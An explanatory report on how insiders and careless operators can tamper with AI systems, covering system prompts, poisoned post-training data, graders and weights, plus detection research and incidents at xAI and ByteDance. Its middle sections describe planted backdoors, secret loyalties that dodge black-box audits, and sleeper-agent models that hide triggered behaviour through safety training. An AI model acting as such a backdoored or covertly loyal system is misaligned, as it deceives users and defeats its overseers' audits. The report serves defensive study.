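# How insiders and careless operators can compromise AI systems built to resist tampering

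## What does it mean for an AI system to resist tampering?

Tampering means altering something without the authority to do so. Engineers have long built devices to resist it, such as payment terminals, smartcards and the sealed modules in which banks keep cryptographic keys. An artificial intelligence (AI) system is harder to seal because it combines numbers learned in training, text, ordinary software and hardware. Many people also work on it at once, and its developer expects to keep changing it after release.

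The question has become practical because organisations now give AI systems real work. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden modifications to advanced models, cite an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. They also suspect that AI companies, which know that outsiders try to seed the public internet with bad data, may underestimate what their own staff could do. Unlike a hacker, those staff and the people who configure and maintain AI systems elsewhere have already been given access.

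### The parts that someone can alter

A chatbot has at least seven parts, and someone can alter any one of them without changing the others.

| Part | What it does | Who changes it in the ordinary course of work |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies the text and examples from which the model learns, first from largely public sources and then, in the post-training that shapes its conduct, from largely private ones | Data teams, and contractors who write or rate examples |
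| Training code | Feeds the data to the model and adjusts the model step by step | Research engineers |
| Weights | Determine, as a very long list of learned numbers, how the model behaves | Engineers who run training or install a new version |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before any user speaks to it | Product staff, or a business customer building on the model |
| Filters | Inspect requests and answers from outside the model and block some of them | Safety and operations staff |
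| Logs | Record what the system did and who changed it | Administrators |
| Hardware | Runs everything above | Data-centre technicians and suppliers |

Every cell in the right-hand column has an entry, and some of the people listed are not those an outsider would expect to have access. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, which applies the experience of personnel security to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) point out that the people who fine-tune models for many technology companies tend to be poorly paid gig workers whose values the companies hardly know.

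The parts also differ in how easily a person can inspect them. Anyone who opens a system prompt can read it, including any sentence that has been changed, but weights can't be read this way. Banerjee and Aarne explain that developers write explicit instructions for conventional software, whereas a model learns its behaviour from patterns in its data, so a poisoned training set leaves no suspicious line of code for a security tool to flag. Some safeguards, such as trained refusals, are also stored in the weights.

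Tampering with one part of a system can also have the same effect as tampering with another. Somebody who wants a model to answer questions it normally refuses might retrain it, but rewriting the system prompt or switching off a filter might be enough. The system would then behave differently even though its weights were identical to the ones the developer approved. A claim that a company has "secured the weights" therefore covers only one row of the table.

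### Integrity, and what counts as losing it

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) lists the three classic aims of information security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can get at the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly modified or destroyed it, and availability means that people can use it when they need it. A system can lose one of these without losing the others. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches their confidentiality, but the original still works as before. An employee who secretly rewrites the system prompt compromises the system's integrity without leaking information or interrupting service.

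Banerjee and Aarne think integrity is more neglected than confidentiality or availability. Outages cost companies revenue, which gives them a financial reason to maintain availability. For confidentiality, a report by the research organisation RAND provides a framework for protecting weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent that maps the threats to integrity and defines levels of protection. Nobody has measured the neglect, so this is their judgement, and their report argues for more work on integrity.

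The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than twenty definitions of *integrity*, and they differ on whether authorized changes violate it. One defines integrity as the "quality of being complete and unaltered", which would make every software update a breach. More of the definitions require only that nobody has altered the data without authority. This second sense is the usable one for an AI system, because its developer alters it all the time.

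This definition doesn't make clear whether a change is authorised when an operator who is allowed to edit a setting types the wrong value. An older definition in the same entry handles this case better. It allows modification "only in a specified and authorized manner" and explicitly rules out accidents. On that reading, permission to edit the system prompt covers only the agreed edit, not a mistake made while editing.

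Several of the definitions refer to changes that are *undetected* as well as unauthorised. This difference reflects two engineering goals. A tamper-resistant system makes unauthorised changes hard to carry out, while a tamper-evident system allows them but leaves a visible trace, as a seal does on a medicine bottle. Couriers once carried paper cipher keys in containers that would show whether anyone had opened them, because a copied key does little damage once its owner knows to stop using it.

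Hardware standards rank tamper evidence below tamper resistance. UL's *Surveying the Physical Landscape* (2017), a presentation by the testing company UL on the American standard for cryptographic devices then in force, puts tamper evidence at the second level and resistance to penetration at the third. In an AI system, someone has to check the evidence, and it has to be stored where the person who made the change cannot alter it. This is why the table lists logs as something to protect as well as a means of protection.

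Neither adjective means much without a threat model, a statement of which attackers the system should withstand and which it need not. A casing that keeps out a curious technician for an hour may not keep out a laboratory with a month to spare. Weingart, who surveyed methods of physical protection, warned that any evaluation of them depends on its date and that owners must repeat it periodically because methods of attack keep developing.

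### Insiders who mean harm, and insiders who do not

The most useful official definition of an insider threat comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes the threat as harm that insiders do, "wittingly or unwittingly", through the access they were given. An insider is anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's people, premises, equipment, networks or information, or knowledge of them. The examples include employees, product developers, contractors, vendors, custodians and repair people. Because the definition covers past access, it also includes former colleagues whose accounts nobody closed.

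Not everyone draws the line there. Martin and Mercer keep the word for a person who betrays trust. Britain's authority on personnel security used a similar definition until 2023, when it moved to one as broad as CISA's, under which, they observe, literally everyone is an insider. The complaint is fair if the aim is to find a traitor. For the integrity of an AI system the broad version works better, because a filter that somebody disabled by mistake is just as disabled. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, boil the idea down to two elements, authorised access and a damaging action, and neither one mentions motive. (Their own interest is in AI models that hold such access themselves, a further kind of insider.)

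People with access do damage in three ways. Malicious insiders do it deliberately, out of grievance or for gain, and sometimes on behalf of an outsider who has recruited them. An engineer who slips doctored examples into the post-training data is one such insider.

The careless insider doesn't intend any of this. CISA distinguishes negligence, where people know the rule and ignore it, from accidents, where they make a mistake. A technician who leaves a test account open because closing it is a nuisance is negligent, while one who mistakenly loads last month's filter settings instead of today's has had an accident. The distinction matters because discipline and training may correct the negligent technician, but the other probably needs a tool that rejects the wrong file.

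In the third case, someone else has taken the insider's credentials. This category comes more from the security industry than from CISA. When the agency revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026) collected reactions from executives at security companies. One of them, Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, listed "compromised" insiders alongside malicious and negligent ones. These executives sell products that address the problem, so their claims about its size deserve some skepticism. The category is still valid, because an outsider with a genuine login can change whatever the account's owner is allowed to change. It also fits CISA's term "unwittingly", since the agency counts clicking a malicious link as an accident.

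An operator, meaning a person who configures, runs, tests or maintains an AI system, is nearly always an insider in CISA's sense. But "insider" refers to a person's access rather than their work, so not every insider is an operator. A custodian with a badge is an insider but has no legitimate reason to alter the model. Operators alter the system as part of their job, so their mistakes can affect it directly. Some operators work for a different company from the one that supplies the model. For example, a company that builds a customer-service assistant on a rented model writes the system prompt and may set the filters, but never touches the weights. Its staff are insiders to the assistant but outsiders to the model.

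### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Nobody can check billions of numbers by eye. Three cryptographic tools do the comparison instead.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different one. A laboratory that records the hash of its weights on Monday and gets another one on Friday knows that the file has changed, but not who changed it or why. The check does not help if the recorded hash is stored next to the file, where an intruder can replace both.

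A digital signature links a file to the holder of a private key. The signer uses the key to produce a code that fits only that file, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. For instance, a release engineer signs each new version of a model, and every server checks the signature before loading the weights. The private key must then be protected, and companies often keep it in a special device. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry describes one that is tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant.

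Attestation applies the same idea to a running machine. The hardware signs a record of which software it has started. A company's key server, for example, might release the key that unlocks the weights only to a machine whose record matches the approved list. Confidential computing, which keeps a machine's own administrator from accessing the software running on it, depends on attestation.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend the first two tools against what they call a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. The developer signs each checkpoint (a saved snapshot of the weights) and verifies its origin at every stage. This should work well against an attacker who lacks the signing key. But the check only shows that the file is the one somebody approved. If the model was poisoned during training, before anyone signed it, it will pass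 the check just as a clean model would.

### Whoever controls the path for change

This weakness is general, and better cryptography will not remove it. Any system that accepts updates must use some test to decide which changes to allow, such as a password, a key, a job title or a colleague's consent. Anyone who passes the test can make a change that the system accepts, without defeating the protection, which is working as designed. An outsider who wants to install an altered model has to steal the signing key or find a flaw in the servers. An employee who runs the signing process can submit the altered model for signing. The hash will then match, the signature will verify and the attestation will look normal.

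In a well-known case from outside AI, Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, had legitimate administrative access to its fibre-optic network, so he did not have to break in. Pistillo and colleagues list him among their insiders because he denied others administrative control over parts of the network.

Safety measures can make tampering easier. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) considers the staff whom regulators want to oversee risky AI systems. To be useful, these people must be able to intervene, for example by shutting a system down or correcting its parameters. This places them past what security engineers call a privilege boundary, a line beyond which a person has more rights over the system. The permissions needed to repair a model are technically much the same as those needed to damage it, so these people become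 worth bribing, coercing or impersonating.

By this argument, an updatable system cannot shut out everyone, and the remaining risk lies with the people who can alter it. Protection can still reduce that risk. A system that five people can alter is safer than one that five hundred can alter, and requiring two people to approve each change prevents any one of the five from altering it alone. Even a change that nobody could prevent may leave a record that someone else will read.

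A manufacturer could stop insiders from misusing updates by fixing the weights, prompt and filters permanently into hardware, but nobody could then repair the system. CISA counts ignoring security patches as negligence, and a sealed system can never be patched. If somebody found a way around its filter, the flaw would remain for as long as the device was in service. Sealing would also make permanent any backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present) that an engineer had already planted. People could still change what is in use, since someone designs the device, and someone decides when to unplug it and which device to plug in next.

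Some parts of an AI system are better suited to being permanent than others. Nobody has an honest reason to rewrite old log entries, and a developer can make a log that accepts only additions. Weights, prompts and filters need to be repairable, so there has to be a way to change them. An organisation can decide how many people are able to make those changes and what they have to do before a change takes effect.

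An AI system has three barriers against tampering, which roughly follow CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* in combining physical security, personnel awareness and principles for handling information. Physical distance keeps people away from the machines, which hinders any tampering that requires touching the hardware. Limits on privileged access reduce how many people may make sensitive changes and how long they hold that permission. Operator procedure governs how those people work, with reviews, tests and checklists that give a colleague the chance to notice a wrong file before it goes live.

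## What can an insider change, and how would anyone notice?

Whether a colleague notices an alteration depends largely on which part of the system the insider changed. Unlike a changed system prompt, a behavioral change made through the weights may go unnoticed until specific circumstances trigger it, and those may never occur during testing. An insider can make changes in five main places.

| What the insider alters | Access needed | Effect on the model | Trace left | Check that could find it |
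|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and settings | Rights to edit the live configuration | Different conduct at once, for everyone using that deployment | The changed text and an entry in the change log | Compare the live text with the approved version |
| Post-training data | Rights to add or edit examples, or a job writing them | New habits, some of which may appear only in certain circumstances | The examples themselves, if someone keeps them | Screen the data and record where each example came from |
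| Reward signals and graders | Rights to edit scoring code, instructions to raters, or ratings | The model learns to do whatever now scores well | Scores that an independent grader would not give | Rescore a sample with a separate grader |
| Training code | Rights to merge code or launch training runs | Anything from a slower run to a different model | Code history and records of the run | Have a second engineer review the code, and confirm that the reviewed version is the one that ran |
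| Weights file | Write access to model storage or release servers | Another model in place of the approved one | A hash that no longer matches | Check the hash at loading and again during service |

The system prompt is the easiest of these to alter and to fix, since restoring the old text undoes the change. Banerjee and Aarne discuss it only in a footnote, where they note that a malicious prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already planted in the weights. A reviewer comparing two versions of the prompt would see an extra phrase but couldn't tell what it did. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of AI agents (models that act through software tools), describes backdoors that respond to an ordinary cue in the agent's context. Cleaning the input doesn't help unless the defender already knows which cue to remove. The user also gets the same reply whether or not the cue is present, so somebody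 has to check what the agent did with its tools as well as what it told the user.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another AI model. An insider who changes how it scores can change what the model learns without adding any bad examples. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists AI-based evaluators, training environments and training code among the things that a rogue employee or model could corrupt. It warns that the damage could compound over time, but includes no experiment to test this.

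Researchers have tested one version of this attack, in which someone falsifies the human ratings used to teach a model which answers people prefer. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, summarises two of these experiments in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026). In one, researchers had to mislabel about 5% of the ratings to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights). In the other, mislabelling 0.5% was enough to cause harmful behaviour in models trained directly on the ratings, without a separate grader. The separate grader in the first study may have offered some protection, but the studies differ in other ways too.

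Engineers already record their edits to training code, but it is harder to verify that a training run did what the approved code should have made it do. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a finished model has a fixed hash, while a model in training changes constantly and has no stable hash to check against. Repeating the run may not verify it, because training involves randomness and even an honest repeat can produce different weights. Saving the full state at every step would let an auditor retrace the run, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to become a major bottleneck.

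They also worry about the code that filters training data. An insider who swaps a good filter for a poor one no longer needs to disguise bad data. They propose planting some samples that the filter should catch and investigating if it misses them. Reese and colleagues add a rarer possibility, a backdoor in the network's design. A hash of the weights would not reveal it, because the weights would be the right ones.

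Replacing the weights file is the most drastic change, and the check for it is the most mechanical, using the hashes and signatures described earlier. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to repeat that check periodically on deployed models, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish *sabotage*, which makes a model worse, from *subversion*, which embeds malicious behaviour so that the model advances the attacker's interests. A sabotaged model might be less intelligent, less able to act on its own or more expensive to run, and a developer who measures performance regularly should notice the decline.

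Broad political bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, is one of the simpler changes an insider can make. Because the slant is always present, evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. It is harder to agree on what counts as neutral and to remove the bias.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding assistant that introduces subtle flaws only when it recognises that it is working on US government software. An ordinary evaluation might never recreate those conditions.

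They consider a sophisticated secret loyalty the gravest long-term threat. By this they mean a model that works out for itself, across many situations, how to help a hidden beneficiary and avoid discovery, without needing a particular trigger. They judge that current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to do this, but they expect that to change soon. The method of attack might be the same as for a backdoor, but the result would depend on the model's capability. Poisoned data that gives today's model a crude bias could lead a more capable one to scheme on the beneficiary's behalf.

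Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, use the term for something more modest that researchers can already build. The loyalty they describe favours one particular person and appears only under a private condition. That condition is a kind of situation, and the response isn't a fixed sentence. This puts it between a backdoor and the autonomous schemer that worries Banerjee and Aarne, which matters when interpreting the paper's detection rates.

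### Why post-training data suits an insider

Banerjee and Aarne name two primary routes for both sabotage and subversion: poisoning pre-training data and poisoning post-training data. An outsider can attempt the first by publishing text where a developer's software will collect it. In this approach, which Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray", the outsider can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it generally requires inside access, although outsiders can have a small influence because developers also learn from users' feedback.

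Banerjee and Aarne give two further reasons to expect success there. An insider may be able to examine the filters and see what they would miss, and developers probably vet private data less rigorously than text from the internet. Both reasons are judgements, as is their rating of insiders as moderately likely attackers. They write that success rates "may" be higher and that lighter vetting is "likely", and they cite no measurements of what companies do.

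Experiments support the claim that poisoned data can get past a filter. In one that Banerjee and Aarne cite, a language model screening the data failed to remove the poisoned samples even though it had been given an exact description of the attack and the behaviour it would produce. Another showed that a model can acquire a backdoor by generalising from training examples that contain neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either kind of poisoning. Screening should still catch clumsier attacks, but an organisation can't assume that the data left after screening is free of poison.

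They rank crude edits to the weights as a lower priority because such edits are easier to detect. If an attacker sets many weights to zero, developers can count the zeros. If an attacker adds random noise, the model's prediction error rises sharply. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training and record the error of each, so a sudden jump stands out.

This reasoning is sound, but it comes from ordinary engineering practice rather than a test, and it fits vandalism better than subversion. Reese and colleagues note that attackers with access to a model's weights have implanted backdoors by editing the weights directly, without access to the training data. Such an edit could leave ordinary performance intact, so that the error curve would not change. A hash check would still reveal the edit if someone had recorded the approved version beforehand.

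### How little poison is enough

In a study that Banerjee and Aarne describe, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 malicious documents in the pre-training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number barely depended on the model's size, even though larger models learn from more text.

An outsider could carry out that attack, since anyone can publish 250 documents, but it shows how small an effective alteration can be. *SilentCall* reports that backdoors in agents, too, depend on the absolute number of poisoned examples. It also reports that once poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, which makes the backdoor much easier to catch.

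Checking a random sample is unlikely to catch a small number of doctored examples. If 250 examples in a million are doctored, a reviewer who reads a thousand at random has only about a 22% chance of seeing even one, and would then have to recognise it.

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for automatic filters. At an average of 1,150 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, 250 documents contain roughly 287,000 tokens. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison. The attacker then has to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is 0.00029% of the total. With a 99% filter, the attacker needs about 29 million. The calculation is a useful warning about filters, but it assumes that 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model nearly 400 times larger than the largest one in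 the study. It also assumes that the filter never removes good data, which real filters do.

Another study they cite, covering 24 models, found that larger models picked up malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did, so making models larger doesn't seem to protect them.

### What later training leaves behind

Safety training may not remove a backdoor that an insider has planted. The main evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. According to Reese and colleagues, Hubinger's team built models that were helpful in normal use but produced hostile or insecure output when a particular condition held. The backdoors survived the standard remedies: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour to penalise it. Adversarial training sometimes taught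 a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it hid the behaviour better. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

*Sleeper Agents* studied backdoors that the researchers had installed on purpose, so it doesn't show how often backdoors occur otherwise. It does show that if an insider alters a model before safety training, the developer can't count on that training to remove the alteration.

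Later work has softened this result slightly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialised form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activity, removed backdoors more effectively even when the defenders didn't know the trigger. After several years of trials, Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem. Defenders can weaken a backdoor but can't be certain they have removed all of it. The safer remedy for an insider's alteration is to restore a version from before the change, if anyone can establish when the change was made.

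### Asking the model

Auditors can look for a planted objective by questioning the model, which they call black-box testing because it needs only the model's answers. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind exercise in which one group trained models to pursue a hidden objective and other groups, with differing degrees of access, tried to discover it. In their summary of the results, Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions. Tools that examine a model's internal activity were able to recover hidden objectives.

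Lamerton and Roger then tried black-box methods on models they had trained to have secret loyalties. They trained open models of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Otherwise the models behaved as normal assistants. The training worked at every size. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 2.5% of those where its condition was absent.

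The auditors used five techniques, from plain questions to more elaborate ways of exposing an altered model, and collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of auditor knowledge. They detected nothing when they knew only that a hidden objective or secret loyalty might exist, or when they knew the circumstances that activated the loyalty. Knowing the politician's name helped, but the best technique still succeeded only 17% of the time. An automated auditor that held longer conversations couldn't tell altered models from ordinary ones until it had both the name and the circumstances.

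The test could also mistake an unaltered model for an altered one. Human reviewers saw loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of 20 conversations with the altered 1.5-billion-parameter model, and in 70% of 20 conversations with its unaltered counterpart. A small model may say alarming things about a politician simply because someone pushed it to. These samples are too small for fine comparisons, but they show why an auditor needs an unaltered model to compare with.

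Inspecting the data worked better than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into benign ones at three concentrations, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had another AI model rate how worrying each one was. Of the conversations given the highest rating, five of seven were poisoned at a concentration of 12.5%, three of five at 6.25%, and one of three at 3.125%. Lamerton and Roger call inspecting the data a primary line of defence and argue that one flagged sample is enough to start an investigation.

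That seems right, but the figures measure how many alarms were genuine, not how much poison the monitor missed. A random hundred conversations from the strongest mixture should contain about a dozen poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them. An insider could also poison far less than 3% of the data. Still, the researchers needed tens of thousands of training examples to install a secret loyalty, compared with fewer than a thousand for a simple backdoor. A more elaborate alteration may therefore leave more evidence in the data, provided someone keeps the data and reads it.

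### Looking inside it

White-box testing, which examines a model's weights or the activity they produce, has a better record. The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 and held successive rounds in which research teams submitted backdoor detectors. Evaluators, including the standards institute NIST, ran each detector on models its developers had not seen, some clean and some with a backdoor.

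The two detection methods that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers a model has learned. It is quick, but the oddities become harder to detect as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's responses to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, but it needs much more computing.

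In the 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0, where 0.5 is chance. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on a small set of 12 models whose backdoors responded less reliably to their triggers. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance. In an earlier round on question-answering models, a similar change had little effect, with a median loss of less than 0.05. This inconsistency makes it harder to rely on a detector's published score. The evaluators also found that detectors tended to overfit to the models used to develop them, and that changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could impair their performance.

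Another technique is to look for signs that a backdoor has become active. TrojAI's evaluators recorded the internal activity of 40 language models reading text with and without a trigger, and used the average difference as a sign of the hidden behaviour. This measure, called a linear probe, had a mean score of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, on the same scale as before. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similarly clear separation in smaller trials with a harmless backdoor that made models switch from English to French or German. It also cautions that the internal features that recognised a trigger were not necessarily the ones that controlled the response, so finding them doesn't guarantee a way to disable the backdoor.

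All these probes were built using knowledge of the trigger, which a defender looking for an insider's work would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes other probes, built from generic contrasts without any information about the trigger, that scored above 0.99 at detecting when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. Lamerton and Roger caution that nobody yet knows whether this carries over to models trained to resist such detection. If it does, an operator could raise an alarm at the moment of misbehaviour without having found the trigger.

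Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that also starts without knowing the trigger or what it does. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, looks for suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 about once in twenty tries. On six models trained to write insecure code, a more variable behaviour, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it does not work on proprietary models, so a customer who only rents such a model cannot use it.

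A scan can also find clues to a hidden behaviour without triggering it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent. The phrases at the top of its list resembled the real trigger, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour. An investigator who only tried each phrase and watched the output would have cleared the model and missed the phrases' shared theme, which indicated where to look next.

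### What a clean result proves

An alarm doesn't prove that an insider tampered with the model. TrojAI's evaluators found that unaltered models often learn false associations, for example between cows and grassy backgrounds, and that detectors flag these as planted triggers. Microsoft also acknowledges that malicious activity or an innocent failure in a model's development could produce backdoor-like behaviour. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs records of who changed what.

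A clean result is stronger evidence when the test rarely misses. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a model has a backdoor, and the model passes Microsoft's scanner. If the scanner misses 5 backdoored models in 41 and never flags a clean one, the chance falls to about 1.3%. Now suppose the developer instead sees a one in ten chance of a secret loyalty of Lamerton and Roger's kind, and questions the model without knowing whom the loyalty benefits. This questioning is expected to flag almost no models, whether or not they have the loyalty, so the chance is still about one in ten after the model passes.

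Even the reassuring figure holds only if the suspect model resembles the ones on which researchers measured the scanner. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI auditor looked for biases planted in test models that were built in different ways. When the auditor had no tools for inspecting a model's internals, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model stated its bias. Such tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding age bias. A detection rate therefore depends on how researchers built their test models as well as on the quality of the detector, and a real insider would have no reason to make a model that describes its own alteration.

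The trials also used much smaller models than the most advanced ones. TrojAI did not cover models above 7 billion parameters, the published trials of Microsoft's scanner stop at 14 billion, and Lamerton and Roger's largest model had 32 billion. Banerjee and Aarne put the most advanced models at hundreds of billions or trillions, so we can't infer a miss rate for models that large from these trials.

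The same caution applies to surveys of models in general use. Reese and colleagues tried TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories, found no coordinated attack, and write that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in the wild. Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on integrity are already happening. They cite a security researcher who in 2025 slipped text into public code that DeepSeek's R1 model learned from, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Both statements can be true, because one person's demonstration isn't a coordinated campaign. But the repository search relied on detectors that can do no better than chance against some backdoors, so it is stronger evidence that crude, common attacks are absent than that rare, careful ones are.

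Banerjee and Aarne conclude that a developer may never be certain of a model's integrity. They recommend combining data checks with white-box tests, then still treating the model as suspect once it is in use by limiting what it can do and monitoring it. They call this last approach, AI control, the least developed of the defences they examined.

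## What have insiders done to AI systems so far?

The best-documented cases of insiders deliberately altering AI systems are much cruder than the backdoors researchers build in laboratories. In four incidents from 2024 and 2025, insiders twice rewrote a chatbot's instructions, once interfered with training runs and once deleted a department's models. Theft is the more familiar insider crime in AI. Reese and colleagues list engineers accused of taking code or trade secrets from Tesla, Google and Yahoo, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the Google engineer, Linwei Ding, received just under a year in prison. The only example of sabotage Reese and colleagues give is an intern at ByteDance. They had little information about the intern in January 2026, but more has come out since.

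### Two edits to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and it answers users on X, his social network. In February 2025, several users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI let anyone read. The line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who thought it would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

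If Babuschkin's account is right, the employee meant well and didn't need to break into anything. Babuschkin blames the employee in his remark about culture, but the same facts suggest that the process that let one person change a public product alone was at least as much at fault.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. In a statement printed in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI called it an unauthorised modification that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics. By the next day, Grok appeared to be working normally.

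By then xAI had a review process for changes to the prompt, and the company said that someone had "circumvented" it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI didn't disclose who did this or how, but the review process didn't stop that person from changing the live system. A server that refuses any prompt without a second person's signature would have been harder to get past.

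xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, as The Decoder (2025) confirms. Anyone can verify the publication, but not the checks, because a published prompt shows the wording and not who approved it. Readers also have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. (Grok failed publicly again that July, though xAI put that episode down to a faulty update.)

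Only xAI's statements attribute the two edits to employees acting without permission. *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, from Platformer, notes that people had wondered since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with its answers for political reasons. The February edit did shield Musk from criticism, but Platformer also found that Grok often contradicted his opinions on immigration and transgender issues, which one would not expect if senior people tightly controlled its answers. If someone senior ordered either change, it was not unauthorised, but nothing xAI has released would settle whether that happened.

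### The intern and the training runs

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models, after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media (Fortune, 2024). *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site ifeng, summarises the fuller account ByteDance gave in an internal notice on 5 November. The company said that in June and July 2024 the intern had written and altered code to attack a research project's training runs because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources.

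ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode (2024) reported. Chinese companies often sue employees, but a claim of this size against an intern is unusual, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). People inside ByteDance told 凤凰网科技 that the company had at first left the matter to Tian's university. They said it sued because he kept publicly denying responsibility and blaming other interns.

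The court of first instance found that Tian had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

Estimates of that damage differ widely. Rumours in 2024 put it at 8,000 affected graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) and losses of ten million dollars or more. According to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, ByteDance called this seriously exaggerated and said that only an internal research project had suffered, not its main models or public services. ByteDance has a reason to play down the harm, but its denial is consistent with its lawsuit, since $1.1 million is about a tenth of the rumoured loss.

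Tian told his own version on a podcast in October 2026. He said another intern had been taking over colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and the team's leader had failed to deal with it, so he had GPT write a program that stalled or stopped that intern's jobs. He says he did this by hand about five times in about ten days. He denies that it was "poisoning" and that he wanted the computing power for himself, but concedes that he acted wrongly and says he accepts the 500,000-yuan award. When asked whether his behaviour had been similar to the other intern's, Tian said he thought not, because the other intern had administrator rights and so did it more openly. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) highlights this remark.

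Former colleagues answered with a long document that three people signed. 凤凰网科技 checked their public profiles and found that two were joint first authors of Goku, a video-generation project the document describes. This makes the document more likely to be genuine, but it doesn't verify the allegations. The colleagues allege that the interference lasted four months. They say it began with LlamaGen, an intern-led project that used no more than 100 GPUs, and moved to Goku after ByteDance started giving Goku more machines in April 2024.

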